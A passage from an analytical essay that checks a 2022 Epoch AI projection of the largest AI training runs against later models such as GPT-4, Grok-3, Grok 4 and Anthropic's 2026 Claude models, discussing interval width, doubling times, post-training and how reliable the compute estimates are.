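The interval is too narrow in most other respects. Every path starts from the same C(2022), so the interval includes no error in the starting level. Sevilla's team expected most compute estimates to be accurate within a factor of two. An error of that size in C(2022) would shift every path by 0.30 orders of magnitude, which is more than the 0.24 between the median and the top of the published range for 2025.

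The projection's description also omits errors in the other compute estimates, mentioning only the resampling of systems. When Sevilla and colleagues bootstrapped their own trends, they multiplied each system's compute by a random factor between 1/2 and 2 in every resample. The omission probably matters little for the growth rates, because independent errors of that size partly cancel across dozens of systems and are small compared with the scatter of the data.

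The simulated paths are smooth curves without scatter, so their interval describes where the trend might be in a given year. The largest run of that year could be well above or below the trend. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) distinguishes a confidence interval, which is for a fixed but unknown quantity such as a growth rate, from a prediction interval, which is for a future observation and has to allow for scatter around the trend as well as uncertainty about the trend.

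AlphaGo Zero illustrates the size of the effect. Between its publication in October 2017 and GPT-3's in May 2020, a trend that doubled every 7.5 months would have risen about 17-fold, but GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If GPT-3 was on the trend, AlphaGo Zero used nearly twelve times as much compute as the trend implied. That gap is 1.1 orders of magnitude, wider than the entire published range for 2025, which spans 0.8.

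Each interval also applies to only one date. Chatfield points out that when a forecaster gives separate 95% intervals for several dates, the chance that at least one observation falls outside its interval is greater than 5%. The band therefore doesn't imply a 95% chance that training compute will stay inside it for the whole period.

The blended rate always lies between the two fitted rates, so no path can grow more slowly than g_slow or faster than the fitted deep learning rate. The lower limit rules out the break in Moore's law that the researchers thought likely. If compute followed the median until 2040, and then hardware stopped improving and budgets grew with the economy at 3% a year, compute would reach 10^32.9 FLOP in 2080. That is six orders of magnitude below the bottom of the published range and still below the median anchor.

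All 10,000 paths also share one model, in which one fast exponential gradually gives way to one slow one. That model may be wrong, or the process may change after the forecast, and Chatfield lists both among the reasons forecasters' intervals tend to be too narrow. Resampling the data does not protect against either. Chatfield also cites a test by Meade and Islam in which bootstrapped intervals for growth curves were "far too narrow".

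The choice of model can add more uncertainty to a forecast than everything within the model. In an example by Draper that Chatfield recounts, ten econometric models used data up to 1980 to forecast the price of oil in 1990. Their forecasts often differed widely, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. Only about 20% of the total forecast variance came from uncertainty about the future within a chosen model, which is the part analysts normally report. Epoch's researchers went somewhat further by mixing three scenarios for the reversion date, but the scenarios differ only in when the slowdown comes.

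## How do the projections compare with the training runs that followed?

The median projection for the largest model in 2025 was 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 2.1 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. The largest known training run was within that range on 1 January 2025, but in February xAI released Grok-3, which used more than three times the compute of the upper bound.

### The 2025 figure

The compute figures for the training runs are also estimates. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had listed 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and had graded the estimates by reliability. The table shows the models most relevant to this comparison. Grok 4 is not on Epoch AI's list, and its figure comes from an Epoch AI summary of findings that was online in September 2026.

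| Model | Release | Estimate (FLOP) | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | High-precision |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High-precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |
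| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | None given |

Epoch AI's formulas count time in years from 2022, so the row for 2025 most naturally means the start of that year. In the next table, the figures after January 2025 are linear interpolations, on a log scale, between the published rows for 2025 and 2030. The medians for 2023 use the starting level of about 10^24.1 FLOP and the growth rates of the worked path above.

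| Date | Largest known run (FLOP) | Projected median | Projected range |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 | 7.3 × 10^24 | not published |
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 | not published |
| January 2025 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10^25 | 7.9 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 |
| February 2025 | Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26 | 9.4 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^25 to 1.7 × 10^26 |
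| July 2025 | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 |
| December 2026 | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^26 | 7 × 10^25 to 2.6 × 10^27 |

In January 2025 the record training run used about 60% of the projected median compute. Grok-3 used nearly five times the median and 2.7 times the top of the projected range for its month. Grok 4 was still 1.7 times the top of the range in July. Because growth slows in the simulation, the true curves run slightly above the straight lines used for these comparisons, but only by a few percent over half a year.

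The projection uses publication dates because the 2022 dataset does. Dating runs by when the computation took place would make the miss earlier. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that recent frontier runs such as Grok-3's took about 100 days, so xAI must have started training Grok-3 by early November 2024.

The overshoot in 2025 came from a single company, xAI. Without it, the largest estimate in July 2025 would have been the one for Claude Opus 4, which equals the interpolated median. The Opus 4 estimate is speculative, but Epoch's entire range for it, 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, is inside the projected interval.

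### After Grok 4

The September 2026 summary still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If nobody has disclosed a larger one since, the largest known run in December 2026 used about half the projected median compute, which is well inside the projected range. The projected median passed Grok 4's compute around June 2026.

Being inside the range at this point is an easy test to pass. The bottom of the published range for 2030 is 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP, almost exactly Grok 4's figure. If developers never trained anything larger than Grok 4, the largest training run would still be inside the 95% interval until about the end of 2029.

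Seventeen months without a new record is also weak evidence of a slowdown. Fourteen months passed between Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Grok-3, which raised the record ninefold, and 31 months passed between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3. The projected median rises smoothly while the actual record rises in jumps, so the record can be above or below the median without any change in the underlying trend.

Over the whole period, training compute has grown faster than the projection assumed. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. That is a doubling every 5.2 months (4.6 to 6.0), so the projection's 6-month doubling time is at the slow end of the interval. Starting from 10^24.1 FLOP in 2022, growth of 5 times a year gives 4 × 10^26 FLOP by July 2025, close to Grok 4's training compute. But it gives about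 4 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, eight times the compute of the largest known training run. Either growth has slowed since mid-2025 or developers have trained larger models without disclosing their compute.

Forecasters in 2025 did not expect this pause. In the median scenario of Epoch AI's report on thresholds, the largest run grows by a factor of 4.6 a year until 2030, and about 30 notable models exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in the conservative scenario, 80 in the aggressive one). The first models above 10^27 FLOP appear in 2026, about a year after the first above 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. By September 2026, no known run had exceeded 10^27 FLOP. The 2022 median, which grows only 3.6 times a year between 2025 and 2030, reaches that level at the very end of 2026. On this point the 2022 projection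 has so far been slightly more accurate than the thresholds report, which had three more years of data, though one new release could reverse that.

### Would a 10-month doubling time have done better?

One reader asked why the 2022 report did not use the 10-month doubling time. The question was fair, because Sevilla and colleagues had found that doubling time for large-scale systems, and the report projected the compute of such systems.

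With a 10-month doubling time, training compute grows 2.3 times a year, or 0.36 orders of magnitude. The following table shows growth at this rate from the same 2022 starting point of 10^24.1 FLOP, with no later slowdown.

| Date | 10-month projection (FLOP) | Record ÷ 10-month projection | Record ÷ published median |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| December 2023 | 6.9 × 10^24 | 7.2 | 2.5 |
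| January 2025 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| February 2025 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 24 | 4.9 |
| July 2025 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 19 | 3.3 |
| December 2026 | 8.4 × 10^25 | 6.0 | 0.5 |

The 10-month projection is too low at every date by a factor of at least three. It reaches GPT-4's level in April 2025, two years after GPT-4 came out, and Grok 4's in early 2029. It projects 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP for 2030, but Grok 4, released in July 2025, was trained with nearly half of that. Doubling the projection's starting level would still leave it too low.

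The pace that best fits the record depends on the end date chosen. From the same starting level, compute doubled every 7.0 months up to January 2025, every 5.0 months up to July 2025, and every 7.0 months up to December 2026. All of these are faster than 7.7 months, the fast end of the interval for large-scale systems. A steady 7.5 months, the pace of record-setting systems after 2016 without the two AlphaGo outliers, would have given 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP for January 2025 and 3.3 × 10^26 for December 2026. The record was 1.3 and 1.5 times those figures, so this projection was closer than the published median on both dates. In February and July 2025 it did worse than the median, missing by factors of about ten and seven.

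The slowdown that the large-scale systems seemed to show in 2022 was probably an effect of the sample, as Sevilla's team had suspected it might be. The 16 systems began with the AlphaGo family, which used unusually large amounts of compute for its time, and a high starting point flattens a fitted line. Epoch's web page for the team's study now refers readers to a later estimate that training compute grows by a factor of 4 to 5 a year.

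### The best models are no longer the largest

The projection concerns the largest training run of each year. For several generations, tracking OpenAI's largest run was nearly the same as tracking its best model, because each GPT generation used about 100 times as much compute as the last. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks while probably using less training compute.

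Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in where compute was most useful. Developers first pre-train a language model to predict text, then improve it in post-training, which includes reinforcement learning (training on rewards for good answers). Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to scale up post-training for reasoning, and tripling the small amount of post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. In a rough example from Epoch's researchers, a developer who had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could use the new techniques to get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

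That explains why OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. The researchers thought OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training a larger model takes more experiments and more carefully made data, and OpenAI faced pressure from competitors, especially in coding. Its spending on research and development compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so a lack of money did not limit the final training run.

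They expected the effect to be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months, so if it started at a hundredth of pre-training compute, it would equal it in eight months. After that, tripling post-training compute would greatly increase the total. They therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5, but acknowledged that shortages of data or training tasks might prevent this.

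The same article notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. A threefold rise over 30 months is a doubling every 19 months, so the compute used for most of the best models grew no faster than the Moore's law trend, while the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year.

Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 are further evidence of this split. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, wrote on 4 December that people tend to overestimate the compute behind its models. McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", each took less than 10^26 FLOP, and many took considerably less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes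 post-training and reinforcement learning.

McCandlish did not name the models, and "most" allows for exceptions. Anthropic's strongest releases of 2026 were Mythos Preview in April and then the Fable 5 series. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov noted that the wording is consistent with Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov thought the frontier models below that threshold were more likely Opus 4.5 to 4.8. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in capability with Mythos Preview, says Anthropic had likely scaled up training compute for that model. Neither source had inside information, so it is still uncertain whether Anthropic's largest runs are above or below 10^26 FLOP.

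Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a stronger claim than McCandlish about what is possible. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one run, because algorithmic progress now drives most gains in capability. Compute would still be essential for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

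Anthropic's sub-10^26 runs need not contradict the projection, since Anthropic may not train the largest models. If they were the largest in the world, the record would be near the bottom of the projected range for December 2026. But they weaken the link between budgets and final runs, and the reversion date depends on that link. At Grok 4's ratio of cost to compute, 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million. That is about 1% of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026, by the figures in Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

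### How firm are the observations?

Epoch AI could calculate compute fairly directly for about a third of its listed models, using either the number of parameters and the amount of data or the hardware and the training time. Where developers had published too little, Epoch AI often estimated compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models with known compute, then read off the compute that matched the unknown model's score. It took the median of these estimates across benchmarks. To check the method, the researchers hid the compute of known models and estimated it. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the true figure, and the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was about two thirds of it.

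An error of a factor of 2.2 in either direction would not change the result for January 2025. Gemini 1.0 Ultra's estimate, which combines benchmark scores with hardware details, would become 2.3 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, both inside the range. At the lower value, Llama 3.1 405B would hold the record instead, and its estimate is more reliable and also inside the range. If the Grok estimates were 2.2 times too high, Grok-3 would still be above the range for February 2025, but Grok 4 would be inside the range for July, for which a factor of 1.7 would be enough.

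Benchmark-based estimates also tend to become too high over time. As algorithms improve, a newer model gets the same score from less compute, so the fitted curve overestimates its compute. For this reason Epoch's researchers gave no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro. They also gave none for reasoning models such as o1 and o3, whose scores also depend on how long the model computes before it answers. Anthropic's remarks are consistent with such overestimates. According to a note by Ethan Mollick quoted in Willison (2025), the company said in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and that future models would be much bigger. In 2026 most of them were still under that level. After McCandlish's statement, Nesov halved an earlier guess of the hardware behind the Opus 4 models.

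Epoch's figures for GPT-4.5 imply two estimates of its training compute that differ by a factor of about three. The list of large models gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The article on GPT-5 puts GPT-4.5's cost slightly below Grok 4's and uses a figure of $200 million for its pre-training, which would buy about 2 × 10^26 FLOP at Grok 4's ratio of cost to compute. The lower estimate is inside the projected range for February 2025, and the higher one is just above it.

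Some disagreements are about what to count. Training compute excludes experiments, so GPT-5 can have used less of it than GPT-4.5 and still have cost more to develop. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model built on it, R1, as one model. It left open whether a smaller model's total should include the compute of a larger model that generated its training data. Arithmetic precision also matters because chips perform 8-bit operations at least twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so equal FLOP counts can represent very different amounts of hardware and money.

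The largest uncertainty in late 2026 is about runs that nobody outside the companies can count. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) notes that labs usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, and that McCandlish, who disclosed it despite the competitive disadvantage, had no access to other developers' figures. Labs have been more open about pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. But better methods and more compute both lower loss, so readers cannot infer the size of a run from the curves.

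They do confirm that both companies have stronger models than they have released. 机器之心 counts three internal Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, and one from OpenAI. Any of these could have used more compute than Grok 4. Nesov guesses that the model Anthropic plans to start pre-training in January 2027 will use 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The projected median for a model released in mid-2027 is about 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP.
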